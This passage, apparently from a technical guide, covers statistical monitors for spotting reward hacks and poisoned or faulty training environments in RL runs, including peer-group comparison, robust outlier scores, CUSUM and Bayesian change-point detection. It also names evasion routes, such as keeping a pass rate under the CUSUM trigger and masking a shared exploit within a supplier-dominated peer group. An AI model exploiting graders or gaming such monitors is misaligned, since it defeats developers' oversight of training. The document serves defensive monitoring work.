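Plateaus and jumps are easy to see on a chart, but smaller movements are harder to interpret because sampling noise also produces them. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 7,473 school-level maths problems. They tested it on the same 1,495 of those problems at 14 checkpoints, with 32 attempts per problem each time. The average pass rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798.

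Progress on individual problems was less smooth. The researchers ignored changes between neighbouring checkpoints that were smaller than 0.125 and counted a reversal whenever two successive remaining changes had opposite signs. 53% of the problems reversed at least once, and 37% at least twice. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since 87% reversed with a threshold of 0.0625 and only 5% with 0.25.

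The threshold of 0.125 was meant to filter out sampling noise. But for a problem with a true pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two estimates of 32 samples each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{32}} = 0.125$$

so a change of exactly the threshold size is an ordinary fluctuation, and 14 checkpoints give 13 chances to see one. If a problem's true pass rate never moved from 50%, it would still show at least one reversal about nine times in ten. At a steady 80% the chance is about eight in ten, and at a steady 90% it is a little under one half. Noise could therefore account for much of the 53%, and possibly most of it. The stricter threshold does not remove the doubt, because a steady 50% problem would cross it in both directions about one time in six, against the 5% observed across all problems.

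Other results in the paper are harder to explain by noise. The average at each checkpoint is taken over 47,840 rollouts, so the overall rise is real. Of the 270 problems that began with pass rates between 37.5% and 62.5%, 59% were still in that range after 100 steps, 30% after 500 steps and 21% at the end. Noise is about equally large at every checkpoint, so it can explain why some problems left the range but not why so many more left as training went on. The order of the problems from easy to hard changed less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last rankings (1 would mean an identical order). Comparing tasks by rank may therefore be more reliable than expecting each task to keep its original pass rate.

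Pass rates also rise on tasks the model has not yet trained on. In a separate run, Li and colleagues sorted the problems from easy to hard by the starting model's results and trained in that order. At step 5,500, the model's average pass rate on the next 500 problems was 56%, compared with 40% for the starting model. So when developers add a task late in training, its first recorded pass rate may well be higher than the one they measured when buying it, even if nothing is wrong.

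### Problems the model forgets

Training can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter maths model by sampling 32 solutions to each validation problem. The share of problems that an earlier checkpoint could solve and a later one could not was often above 10% and reached 35%. Meanwhile, the model kept learning to solve others. Reward on the training tasks rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on the validation problems stopped improving after about 140.

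Some of this forgetting must be luck. If one success in 32 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved, a problem with a steady 3% pass rate will look solved at one checkpoint and unsolved at the next 23% of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used 256 attempts per problem, which reduces this effect. Some problems that the starting model never solved became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. On two hard benchmarks, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training set, while the chance of success on a single attempt went from 37.3% to 37.7%. They attribute the decline to training that keeps reinforcing the solutions the model already prefers. Problems solved in seven or eight of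 eight attempts made up 16% of the training weight at the start and 64% by the end.

Most of that loss would not show on a reward curve. If the pass rate on a task drops from 2% to 0.2%, a group of 8 rollouts will usually contain no passes both before and after the drop. A monitor is more likely to detect tasks that switch between a few passes and none.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how many prompts switched between unsolved and solved. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the same 1,024 prompts at every step and called a prompt solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. Over a few steps, 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way. A second run from the same starting point gave 118 and 103. These prompts were hard for the model, and a prompt whose pass rate stayed at 1% would change label between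 two checkpoints half the time by chance.

They repeated the exercise with 512 programming problems and 8 rollouts per problem. At each step the model solved between 11% and 15% of the problems it had failed at the step before. The number of unsolved problems still rose from 153 to 163 over four steps, because the model also failed problems it had previously solved. The published counts imply that there were between 19 and 27 of these at each step.

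The study looked for a sign that a model is about to solve a problem. A problem was more likely to be solved soon if the model's failed attempts were less certain near the beginning, relative to the rest of the response. When this signal was used to compare a programming problem that was soon solved with one that stayed unsolved, it ranked the first higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for a reviewer to reliably tell an honest jump from a suspicious one, and computing the signal requires the model's probabilities for every word, which few logs include.

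### Waiting for the first pass

The monitor has to send a task to a reviewer once it has stayed at zero for too long. The right cutoff depends on how long honest tasks take to solve, and a simple model shows how misleading the average time can be.

Count only the steps at which the model attempts the task, and suppose that the task has a constant chance $q$ of its first pass at each of them. The chance that it is still unsolved after $t$ steps is $(1-q)^t$. Now let $q$ differ between tasks according to a Beta(1, $b$) distribution, which has density $b(1-q)^{b-1}$ between 0 and 1, so that low values are the most common. Its average is $1/(1+b)$. Averaging over all tasks gives the share still unsolved:

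$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^t\, b(1-q)^{b-1}\,dq = b\int_0^1 (1-q)^{b+t-1}\,dq = \frac{b}{b+t}$$

With $b = 99$, the average chance is 1% per step. The table compares these tasks with tasks that all have a chance of exactly 1%.

| Steps | Unsolved if $q$ varies | Unsolved if every $q$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | practically none |

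In a collection of 10,000 honest tasks, about 900 would still be unsolved after 1,000 steps in the first case, and probably none in the second. The first distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very long waits are far more common than one would expect from the typical wait. Its mean waiting time is infinite, so the average a developer measures keeps growing as the run gets longer. The longer a task has gone unsolved, the longer it is likely to remain so, because the tasks left over mostly have low $q$. If a task has gone unsolved for 1,000 steps, the median further wait is 1,099 steps.

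A three-sigma rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations above the mean. For normally distributed data, this happens about once in 740 cases. If a developer assumes that every task has a 1% chance per step, the mean wait is 100 steps with a standard deviation of 99.5, so the alarm threshold is 398 steps. Even if the assumption holds, 1.8% of honest tasks will set off the alarm, and if $q$ varies as above, 20% will.

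The developer could instead estimate the mean and standard deviation from the run itself, assigning each unsolved task the current step count. After 1,000 steps these would be about 239 and 307, which puts the alarm at step 1,158. The run hasn't lasted that long, so the rule can't flag anything, including a task whose broken grader rejects every answer. After 10,000 steps the alarm would be at step 4,346 and would flag 2.2% of honest tasks, or about 220 of 10,000, compared with the 13 or 14 expected from a bell curve. The long waits inflate the standard deviation, and the alarm step changes with the length of the run. Robust outlier scores, which the next section covers, reduce this problem.

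The same rule has the opposite problem when applied to step-to-step changes, because it raises false alarms. In the Manufactoria experiment, each step had 768 rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.5%, three standard errors of the change between two steps is about 1.1 percentage points if the rollouts are independent, so the honest climb to nearly 100% would trigger the alarm repeatedly.

### How much of the tail is assumption

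Published data support one part of this model well, namely that tasks differ enormously in how easily a given model solves them, as Kim and colleagues' maths questions showed. Any such variation makes long waits more common than if all tasks were alike. Some sound tasks also go unsolved for a whole run, as the five-digit multiplications and the hardest DELTA family did.

The exact shape of the tail is an assumption, because it depends on how many tasks have a $q$ very close to zero, which short experiments cannot measure. A Beta(2, 198) distribution also has an average of 1% but contains fewer near-impossible tasks, and it leaves 2.7% of tasks unsolved after 1,000 steps instead of 9%. Zhu and colleagues chart the distribution of times to first pass, but the averages they print, about 1.2 steps, cover only the first three steps of each run. Those averages can't determine the shape of the tail,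 since the table's two columns barely differ even after ten steps.

Screening also changes the tail, since some buyers reject tasks with pass rates below 2–3%. A task with a 2% pass rate has a 15% chance of at least one pass in a visit of 8 rollouts, so fewer than 1% of such tasks would remain unsolved after 30 visits. If a task's true pass rate meets the threshold, a long run without a pass is therefore more suspicious than the model above implies. However, some tasks get through the screen by luck, and visits can be hundreds of steps apart.

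The weakest assumption is that $q$ is constant. In the multiplication experiments, the chance of a pass depended on what the model had already learned from easier problems. In DELTA, the chance was close to zero for hundreds of steps and then rose for a whole family of tasks at about the same time. First passes within an environment can therefore arrive in clusters, and a hundred tasks may start to pass together because the model learned one thing.

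A developer can check the tail in its logs by plotting the share of tasks still unsolved against the number of visits, with both axes logarithmic. The Beta(1, $b$) model predicts that the curve will straighten into a line with a slope of −1, whereas if every task had the same chance of being solved, the curve would keep getting steeper. The plot has to include tasks that were never solved and tasks that the developer retired early. The standard way to handle such incomplete records is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

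## Comparing an environment with its peers

A 30-point jump in one environment's pass rate is hard to interpret on its own, because pass rates on sound tasks can jump that far too. If similar environments all jumped over the same steps, the model probably learned something they have in common. If only one did, a person should read its rollouts. Statisticians use the same kind of comparison, called peer group analysis, to detect payment card fraud.

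### Two ways to judge a card account

A bank can judge an account against its own history using break-point analysis, which flags the account when recent transactions differ sharply from earlier ones. This method suits accounts with steady activity. Bolton and Hand (2002) note in their review, *Statistical Fraud Detection*, that cumulative spending on an individual card tends to rise in a nearly straight line, so a sudden jump or change of slope deserves investigation.

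Many honest customers change their habits at the same time, so a model of one customer's past spending may flag ordinary shopping. Hand (2007), in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, gives the example of Christmas. Peer group analysis instead checks whether an account still behaves like the accounts it used to resemble. Spending on those accounts rises at Christmas too, so the seasonal rise cancels out.

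Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tested the method on four months of data from about 4,000 accounts. None had any fraud in the first three months, and about 6% did in the fourth. They split the first three months into eight windows and described each account in each window by three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how widely spending was spread across kinds of merchant. They rescaled the windows to make them comparable, then looked for the accounts whose 24 numbers were closest to the target account's.

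In the fourth month, they recalculated the three numbers every night from the previous seven days. They compared each account with the 100 most similar accounts that had been active in that week, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^T C^{-1} (y-\mu)}$$

where $y$ holds the target's three numbers, $\mu$ holds the peers' averages, and $C$ is the peers' covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If $d$ exceeded a threshold, the account received a flag. The researchers did not test accounts on days when they had no transactions.

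To check whether peer groups add anything, Weston and colleagues also ran a version in which every other account served as a peer. They concluded that peer groups can find frauds that do not look unusual against the whole population. For example, a customer who normally spends very little may start spending an amount typical for the bank but not for similar customers.

### Choosing peers for an environment

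In a training run, environments replace accounts, rollouts replace transactions, and a window of training steps replaces a week. For each window, the monitor can compute an environment's gain in pass rate, the average variance of reward within its prompts, and the share of its tasks that improved. It then groups environments whose earlier windows were similar, follows each group through later windows, and flags any environment that departs from its group.

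A new environment has no earlier windows, so the monitor must find its peers another way. Weston and colleagues note that analysts sometimes know the groups in advance. For example, an employer can compare staff with the same job description, and an IBM system for detecting health-care fraud grouped by geography and medical speciality. Four properties matter most for grouping environments.

The domain matters because a new skill may raise pass rates throughout one domain and leave the others where they were.

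The starting pass rate matters because tasks with pass rates near 50% produce the largest training updates. It also affects how to interpret a gain, since a rise from 3% to 13% multiplies the odds of passing by 4.8, while a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5. The monitor should measure the starting rate on different rollouts from those it uses to compute the gain. Otherwise it will group an environment whose starting rate is high by chance with easier environments, and that environment will seem to improve less than they do.

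Task length and grader type matter because long tasks and all-or-nothing graders both tend to produce longer plateaus.

The supplier should not be one of the matching properties. If a supplier's environments all share a fault, comparing them only with each other would hide it.

Matching environments on all four properties leaves too few to compare. Five domains, four bands of starting pass rate, three task lengths and three grader types make 180 combinations, so 2,000 environments would average only 11 per combination, and many combinations would have fewer. The monitor can instead compare each environment with its nearest neighbours, which are the most similar environments even if they don't match exactly. Weston and colleagues describe a way to choose the size of the peer group separately for each account.

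Some accounts have no good peers. Weston and colleagues measure the quality of a peer group by the average squared distance between the target and its peers over the earlier period, and use this measure to select the accounts their method can handle. A developer could measure the peer groups of environments in the same way and send environments with poor peer groups to human reviewers, since a normal score would mean little for them.

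### How an outlier escapes the ordinary z-score

Suppose ten environments in one peer group gain 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 31 points over the same window. The usual z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 8.8 and the standard deviation is 7.9, so the last environment scores

$$z = \frac{31 - 8.8}{7.9} \approx 2.8$$

which is below the common threshold of 3. Yet the other nine environments have a mean of 6.3 and a standard deviation of only 1.6. The large value escapes because it is part of the calculation, where it raises the mean and makes the standard deviation five times as large. Statisticians call this effect masking.

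In a group of $n$ values, no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 2.85 for ten values. Even if the last environment had gained 95 points, its z-score would have been only 2.84. A three-sigma rule can therefore never flag anything in a group of ten or fewer.

A more robust score uses the median, here 6.5, and the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, take each value's distance from the median and then the median of those distances, which is 1.5. The score is

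$$M = \frac{31 - 6.5}{1.4826 \times 1.5} \approx 11$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. An extreme value barely affects either median, so it still stands out.

Leaving the target out of its own group, as peer group analysis does, also solves the problem if there is only one outlier. The ordinary z-score then rises to 15.6. But if the environment that gained 9 points had also gained 31, each of the two would inflate the standard deviation used to score the other, and both would score only 2.6. The table shows how both scores, calculated from all ten values, change as environments that gain 31 points replace more of the honest ones, starting with the highest.

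| Environments gaining 31 points | Ordinary z-score of each | Median-based score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| 2 of 10 | 1.9 | 11.0 |
| 4 of 10 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The median-based score works until half the group is abnormal, and then it fails completely.

The example also assumes precise measurements. Honest gains that differ by only a few points are plausible for environments with many rollouts. At a pass rate near 50%, it takes about 2,200 independent rollouts at each end of the window to measure a gain with a standard error of 1.5 points. With 8 rollouts at each end, the standard error is 25 points and a gain of 31 is unremarkable. The monitor can allow for this by adding the environment's own sampling error to the spread of the group:

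$$M' = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\sqrt{(1.4826 \times \text{MAD})^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}}$$

For an environment with 8 rollouts at each end, the score falls from 11 to about 1.

### Several measurements at once

An environment can look normal on each measurement separately but have an unusual combination of them. If the gain in pass rate and the share of tasks that improved have a correlation of 0.8 across a peer group, an environment two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, which is ordinary. An environment two standard deviations above average on gain and two below on the share of tasks has a distance of 6.3. A few of its tasks must have improved enormously while most did not, possibly because the model found an exploit in those few.

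**Robust Mahalanobis distance.** Outliers distort the peers' averages and covariances, just as they distort a standard deviation. One standard method, the minimum covariance determinant, estimates both from the most tightly packed part of the group, such as three-quarters of it. The program computes the mean and covariance of a small random subset, measures every environment's distance from it, and keeps the closest three-quarters. It repeats these steps with the environments it kept until the subset stops changing, then tries many other starting subsets and keeps the tightest result. After enlarging the covariance to make up for the quarter it left out, it measures the distance of every environment. Weston and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which only the 75% of accounts in each group that had stayed closest to their own peers could serve as peers for other accounts that day.

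The method assumes that honest environments form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If each environment has three measurements and these are jointly normal, about one in a thousand honest environments will have a squared distance above 16.3. The assumption fails when some environments are still on a plateau and others have already climbed, because they then form two clouds, and the program may flag the whole of the smaller one. With three measurements, the method must also estimate three averages and six variances and covariances, and ten environments are too few to do this reliably.

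**Local outlier factor.** This method compares how crowded an environment's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each environment and calls the distance to the $k$-th one its $k$-distance. The reach from environment $A$ to a neighbour $B$ is the actual distance between them or $B$'s $k$-distance, whichever is larger, which stops very small distances from having too much influence. The density around $A$ is one divided by its average reach to its neighbours. The local outlier factor is then

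$$\mathrm{LOF}(A) = \frac{\text{average density around } A\text{'s neighbours}}{\text{density around } A}$$

A value near 1 is normal. For the ten gains above, with $k = 3$, the environment that gained 31 points has a factor of about 19, and the next highest is 1.5.

Because the comparison is local, the method can handle one cluster on a plateau and another that is still improving, but it can also miss faulty environments that resemble each other. If four faulty environments gain 30, 31, 31 and 32 points, each has the other three as its nearest neighbours, and their factors lie between 0.9 and 1.2. Any group of faulty environments larger than $k$ can go undetected in this way. A larger $k$ reduces the risk but starts to flag small clusters of sound environments. The result also depends on the units, so a measurement with a wide numerical range can dominate the others unless the developer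 rescales them.

**Isolation forest.** An isolation forest measures how easy it is to separate an environment from the rest. The program draws a random sample, picks a measurement at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random point between the lowest and highest values. It keeps cutting the pieces until each environment stands alone, then repeats the process with many other samples. Outliers tend to need few cuts. If $h$ is the average number of cuts an environment needs and $c$ is the number expected for a typical member of a sample of that size, the score is

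$$s = 2^{-h/c}$$

which is 0.5 for a typical environment and approaches 1 for an extreme one. In the example, the first cut has an 81% chance of landing in the gap between 9 and 31, which isolates the last environment immediately. It needs 1.2 cuts on average, compared with 3.9 for a typical member of a group of ten, so its score is 0.81.

The method makes no assumption about how data from sound environments are distributed, and it is fast on large collections. However, each cut uses only one measurement, so an environment whose values are unusual only in combination may take many cuts to isolate. Irrelevant measurements also weaken the method. If a developer uses the gain along with nine measurements unrelated to faults, only about one cut in ten will use the gain. The scores are not probabilities, and some environment always has the highest score, even if all are sound.

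### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. In a hypothetical example from Bolton and Hand, a detector correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones. If one record in a thousand is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 alarms are correct.

Measured figures are hard to find. Bolton and Hand explain that organisations often censor their results and withhold the details of their methods, which criminals could use to avoid detection. Weston and colleagues plotted the share of frauds missed against the number of flags raised, but did not give the share of flags that were correct.

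That share would not hold at a working bank anyway. Hand reports 4,159 accounts in the test data, of which 241 (5.8%) had fraud in the last month. Bolton and Hand quote a figure of 0.04% for the share of fraudulent accounts among all those active in a month, which is about 145 times lower. Suppose a detector catches 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts. About 42% of its alarms would be correct on the test data, but only about 0.5% would be at the lower rate.

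Bolton and Hand describe two similar systems for health-care billing. One, from 1992, compared each observation with those it should most resemble, such as those from similar areas. The other sorted the practice profiles of Australian family doctors from normal to abnormal. Bolton and Hand do not report how many alarms from either system were right. They cite an estimate by a statistician at Utah's Medicaid fraud bureau that up to 10% of $800 million in annual claims might be stolen. If so, fraud may be far more common there than on payment cards, and alarms would be right far more often.

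For environments, the share of alarms that are correct depends on what the developer counts as a fault. Anthropic's review flagged over 10% of its environments. If one environment in ten is faulty, Bolton and Hand's hypothetical detector, which is 99% accurate, would be right in 92% of its alarms. If the developer cares only about deliberate poisoning, and one environment in 10,000 is poisoned, about 1% of the alarms would be right. Both figures are optimistic because reward curves can't identify faults that accurately.

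Developers can match the number of flags they raise to the number they can investigate. Hand suggests this approach for banks, which would try to miss as few frauds as possible with a fixed number of investigations. Confirmed cases can also make later alarms more accurate. In a comment published with Bolton and Hand's review, the statistician Leo Breiman said his impression was that detectors trained on known frauds raise fewer false alarms, because they flag only departures that resemble earlier frauds. For the same reason, they may miss new kinds of fraud. A developer with a file of confirmed reward hacks could train such a detector on the reward curves from those cases and keep the peer comparison for new kinds of fault.

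### When the peer group is wrong

A small peer group gives a poor estimate of what is normal. Suppose honest gains follow a bell curve and the monitor flags any environment more than three standard deviations from the mean of its peers, leaving the environment itself out of the calculation. If the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, the monitor would flag 0.27% of honest environments. Estimating them from 100 peers raises that to about 0.35%, from 20 peers to 0.9%, and from 5 peers to 5.2%. Among 1,000 honest environments, this means about 4 false alarms with 100 peers and 52 with 5, and heavy tails would add more.

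A large group can also be badly chosen. If it mixes environments that give partial credit with ones that don't, their different learning speeds widen the spread and hide real anomalies. If most of its members are stuck at zero, the MAD is zero and any gain produces an infinite score, unless the monitor adds sampling error as above. Even in a well-chosen group, the first environment to leave a plateau will look abnormal until the others follow, so a reviewer should check again after a few more windows before blaming the supplier.

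The most serious failure occurs when one supplier provides most of the group. Suppose four sound environments gain 4, 5, 5 and 6 points, and six from a large supplier share an exploitable grader and gain 29, 30, 31, 31, 32 and 33. The median is 29.5 and the MAD is 3. The supplier's environments all score below 1, while the four sound ones score between −5.3 and −5.7. The monitor would flag the sound environments for slow learning and pass the faulty ones. Robust methods make this worse in one respect, because they are designed to discount the minority.

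One remedy is to compare each environment only with those of other suppliers. In this example, the large supplier's environments would stand far above the other four, though four peers are too few for a reliable score. Another remedy is to limit how many environments each supplier can contribute to a group, or to take each supplier's median first and compare those medians. Break-point analysis also helps because it compares each environment with its own past, so it can detect a jump even when the model discovers a shared exploit and the whole group rises together. However, it can't distinguish that jump from one caused by a new skill.

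When one company supplies every environment of a certain kind, such as all the imitations of a particular spreadsheet program, there are no outside peers for comparison. The developer could then build a few similar tasks itself, with graders it has checked carefully, and train on them alongside the purchased ones. If the model is learning to use spreadsheets, its scores should rise on both sets. If they rise only on the purchased tasks, the model may have learned something about the supplier's grader, or the developer's own tasks may be harder.

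## Detecting a change while training runs

A peer comparison needs a window of training steps. If a hack starts near the end of a long window, the earlier rollouts dilute its effect, but a short window holds too few rollouts for a reliable measurement. Sequential change detection avoids fixed windows by updating a running score as results arrive and raising an alarm once the evidence for a change is strong enough.

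### The cumulative sum test

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. For pass/fail data it needs two numbers: the normal pass rate $p_0$ and a changed pass rate $p_1$ that the developer wants to detect. Each rollout then contributes the logarithm of how much more probable its result is under $p_1$ than under $p_0$:

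$$\ell_n = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if rollout } n \text{ passes} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

If the normal rate is 20% and the changed rate is 40%, a pass adds 0.693 and a failure subtracts 0.288. The monitor keeps a running sum, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_n \ge h$$

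Starting from zero, the results fail, pass, fail, pass, pass give sums of 0, 0.69, 0.41, 1.10 and 1.79.

The reset matters because the sum falls during normal training, which makes up most of a run. At a 20% pass rate it falls by 0.092 per rollout on average, so without the reset it would be near −915 after 10,000 rollouts. If the pass rate then rose to 40%, the sum would take about 8,700 more rollouts to return to zero.

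Bourazas explains in *SPC slides 7*, a set of lecture slides on quality control, that charts which judge each observation separately suit large, abrupt shifts, while CUSUM detects small, lasting ones much faster. A chart of the first kind might raise an alarm whenever at least 7 of a task's 8 rollouts pass. If the pass rate stays at 20%, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 95,000 rollouts. If the rate rises to 40%, the rule takes about 940 rollouts on average to detect the change, while a CUSUM with false alarms at least as rare takes about 110.

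### False alarms against delay

The threshold sets the average number of rollouts between false alarms, which is at least $e^h$. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a short proof. Let $L_n = e^{\ell_n}$ be the likelihood ratio of a single rollout. In the example it is 2 for a pass and 0.75 for a failure, so at the normal pass rate it averages $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 1$. Now define a second running quantity, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

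$$R_n = L_n\,(R_{n-1} + 1), \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Because $L_n$ averages 1, $R_n$ grows by 1 per rollout on average, so the average value of $R$ when the monitor stops equals the average number of rollouts so far. If the monitor stops only when $R$ reaches $e^h$, that average must be at least $e^h$. The exponential of the CUSUM sum never exceeds $R$, so CUSUM takes at least as long to reach the same threshold.

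The delay after a real change depends on how fast the sum then climbs. Its average gain per rollout is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two pass rates look in the data:

$$D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

For a change from 20% to 40%, $D$ is 0.105 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A threshold of 13.8 allows at most about one false alarm per million rollouts on average, and the delay is about $13.8/0.105$, or 132 rollouts. This estimate ignores fluctuations in the sum and any overshoot past the threshold. A bound on the average delay from Shin and colleagues gives 154 rollouts.

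Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 22 rollouts to the delay. Small changes take many more rollouts to detect than large ones. The table uses a threshold of 13.8 and a normal pass rate of 20%, with the test tuned separately to each change.

| Pass rate after the change | Nats per rollout | Approximate delay in rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.007 | 1,870 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 490 |
| 40% | 0.105 | 132 |
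| 60% | 0.382 | 36 |
| 80% | 0.832 | 17 |

If the developer tunes the test to detect a pass rate of 40%, the sum tends to rise only when the true pass rate is above 29.3%. A lasting rise from 20% to 28% may therefore never cause an alarm, and a poisoner who knew the settings could keep the pass rate below 29.3%. Detecting drops as well as rises requires a second sum with its own $p_1$. A developer who runs thousands of these tests at once needs a higher threshold.

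If both pass rates are known, no other method can do much better than CUSUM. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) proposed simple stopping rules that become optimal as false alarms become rarer. According to Shin and colleagues, later work proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all methods with equally rare false alarms.

The time needed to collect 132 rollouts depends on whether the test monitors a task, an environment or a supplier. At 8 rollouts per visit, a single task needs 17 visits, which would take about 5,900 updates in Zhang and colleagues' first training stage. An environment with 400 of their 11,086 tasks would collect 132 rollouts in about 14 updates. The test is therefore practical for large environments and for suppliers, but too slow for most single tasks.

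### Why a raw reward curve sets it off

The guarantee assumes that the normal pass rate stays at $p_0$, but training is meant to raise it. For example, an honest environment that gets 10 rollouts per update might improve steadily from 20% to 40% over 1,000 updates. The sum begins to climb once the pass rate exceeds 29.3%, and it typically reaches 13.8 before update 600, when the pass rate is about 32%. If the monitor restarts after each alarm, it raises a new one about every 13 updates once the rate settles at 40%.

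Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, notes that most research fixes the frequency of false alarms for one given pre-change distribution. He instead fixes an acceptable detection delay for a given change and makes false alarms as rare as possible. A developer could do the same by first deciding how many rollouts of a suspected hack are tolerable. Neither approach removes the drift in reward during training, so the monitor has to model it.

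### Testing against a forecast

One fix is to replace the constant $p_0$ with a forecast $p_{0,t}$ that changes with the training step. The forecast could extend the environment's own recent trend, or use the curves of similar environments in an earlier run. The monitor then tests for a fixed multiple of the forecast odds. A rise in the pass rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds of passing by 2.67. The same multiple takes a forecast of 50% to 73%, and detecting that change takes 129 rollouts, almost the same as before.

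The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the monitor makes each forecast from earlier data and the honest pass rate never exceeds that forecast. The likelihood ratio then averages at most 1 at every step, which is all the proof requires.

A forecast that is even slightly too low can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the forecast is 20%, the test is tuned to detect a rise to 40%, and the threshold is 13.8. If the honest rate is really 22%, the guaranteed average time between false alarms falls from a million rollouts to about 40,000. If it is 25%, the guarantee falls to about 440. The true averages are longer than these minimums, but they also shrink steeply. The developer can protect against such errors by adding a margin to the forecast. Treating any rate up to 25% as normal restores the original guarantee, but it roughly doubles the delay in detecting a rise to 40%, to about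 255 rollouts.

If the monitor refits the trend every few updates, the forecast follows a slowly spreading hack, and the residual (the gap between the measured and forecast pass rates) stays small. Freezing the forecast while the running sum of residuals is high reduces this problem, but the forecast then also fails to follow honest improvements.

Some changes affect every environment in the run, such as a new learning rate or a different sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's outputs are). The monitor can estimate this shared change from the median change in log-odds across all the other environments and add it to the forecast. If the median change is a 50% rise in the odds of passing, a forecast pass rate of 20% becomes 27%. The median for environments in the same domain may be a better estimate.

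This correction can't remove jumps that happen at different times, so the first environment to leave a plateau will still set off the test.

**Correlated rollouts.** The test treats the rollouts on a task as independent, but they usually aren't. If an environment's average pass rate is 20% and its tasks differ enough to give the correlation $\rho = 0.25$, the likelihood ratio for a group of eight can average about 5.6 when it should average 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

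The best remedy is to score each rollout against a forecast for its own task, because much of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty. Task-level forecasts also prevent false alarms when the developer retires easy tasks and the mix changes. Some correlation usually remains because estimates for single tasks are noisy, but the monitor can correct for it by multiplying the threshold by the earlier variance factor, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With eight rollouts and $\rho = 0.25$, the factor is 2.75, which raises the threshold to about 38 and the delay to about 360 rollouts.

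### Bayesian change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a method that reports the probability of a change directly. It tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of observations since the last change. At any moment the monitor holds a probability for every possible run length, and it updates all of them when a new observation arrives:

1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new observation is, given only the data in that run. For pass/fail data, a run with $a$ passes and $b$ failures predicts a pass with probability $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$, if all pass rates were equally likely at the start.
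2. It multiplies the probability of each run length by that prediction and by $1-H$ to get the probability that the run continues. $H$ is the hazard, the assumed chance of a change at each step.
3. It multiplies by the prediction and by $H$ instead, and adds up the results over all run lengths, to get the probability that a change has just happened.
4. It rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to 1.

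The result shows how likely a change is and when it probably occurred, so a reviewer knows which rollouts to read. Storage grows with the length of the stream, but Adams and MacKay suggest dropping very improbable run lengths, which keeps the average memory and computation per step constant.

The probability that a task's pass rate has changed depends heavily on the hazard, which is how often changes occur. Suppose the rate has long been 20%, the next visit produces 7 passes in 8, and the developer assumes that changes happen only between visits. At a 20% pass rate, that result occurs by chance about once in 12,000 visits. If the hazard is one change per 1,000 visits, the probability that the rate has changed is about 58%. If it is one per 100,000 visits, the probability is about 1.3%. Developers rarely know which hazard is closer to the truth.

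*Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, describes Albert Shiryaev's classical rule for acting on such probabilities. Shiryaev assumed that the change is equally likely to occur at each step and showed that the best policy is to stop and raise an alarm as soon as the probability of a change passes a fixed level. If that level is 99%, at most 1% of the alarms are false, but this is guaranteed only if the assumptions are right.

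Adams and MacKay's model fits raw reward curves badly because it treats observations between changes as independent draws from one fixed distribution. A legitimate pass rate that climbs smoothly therefore looks like a series of small jumps. The model works better on residuals from a forecast. Adams and MacKay demonstrated it on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns and the dates of mining disasters. In the well data, the detected changes matched the visible jumps, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for any of the three datasets.

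### E-detectors

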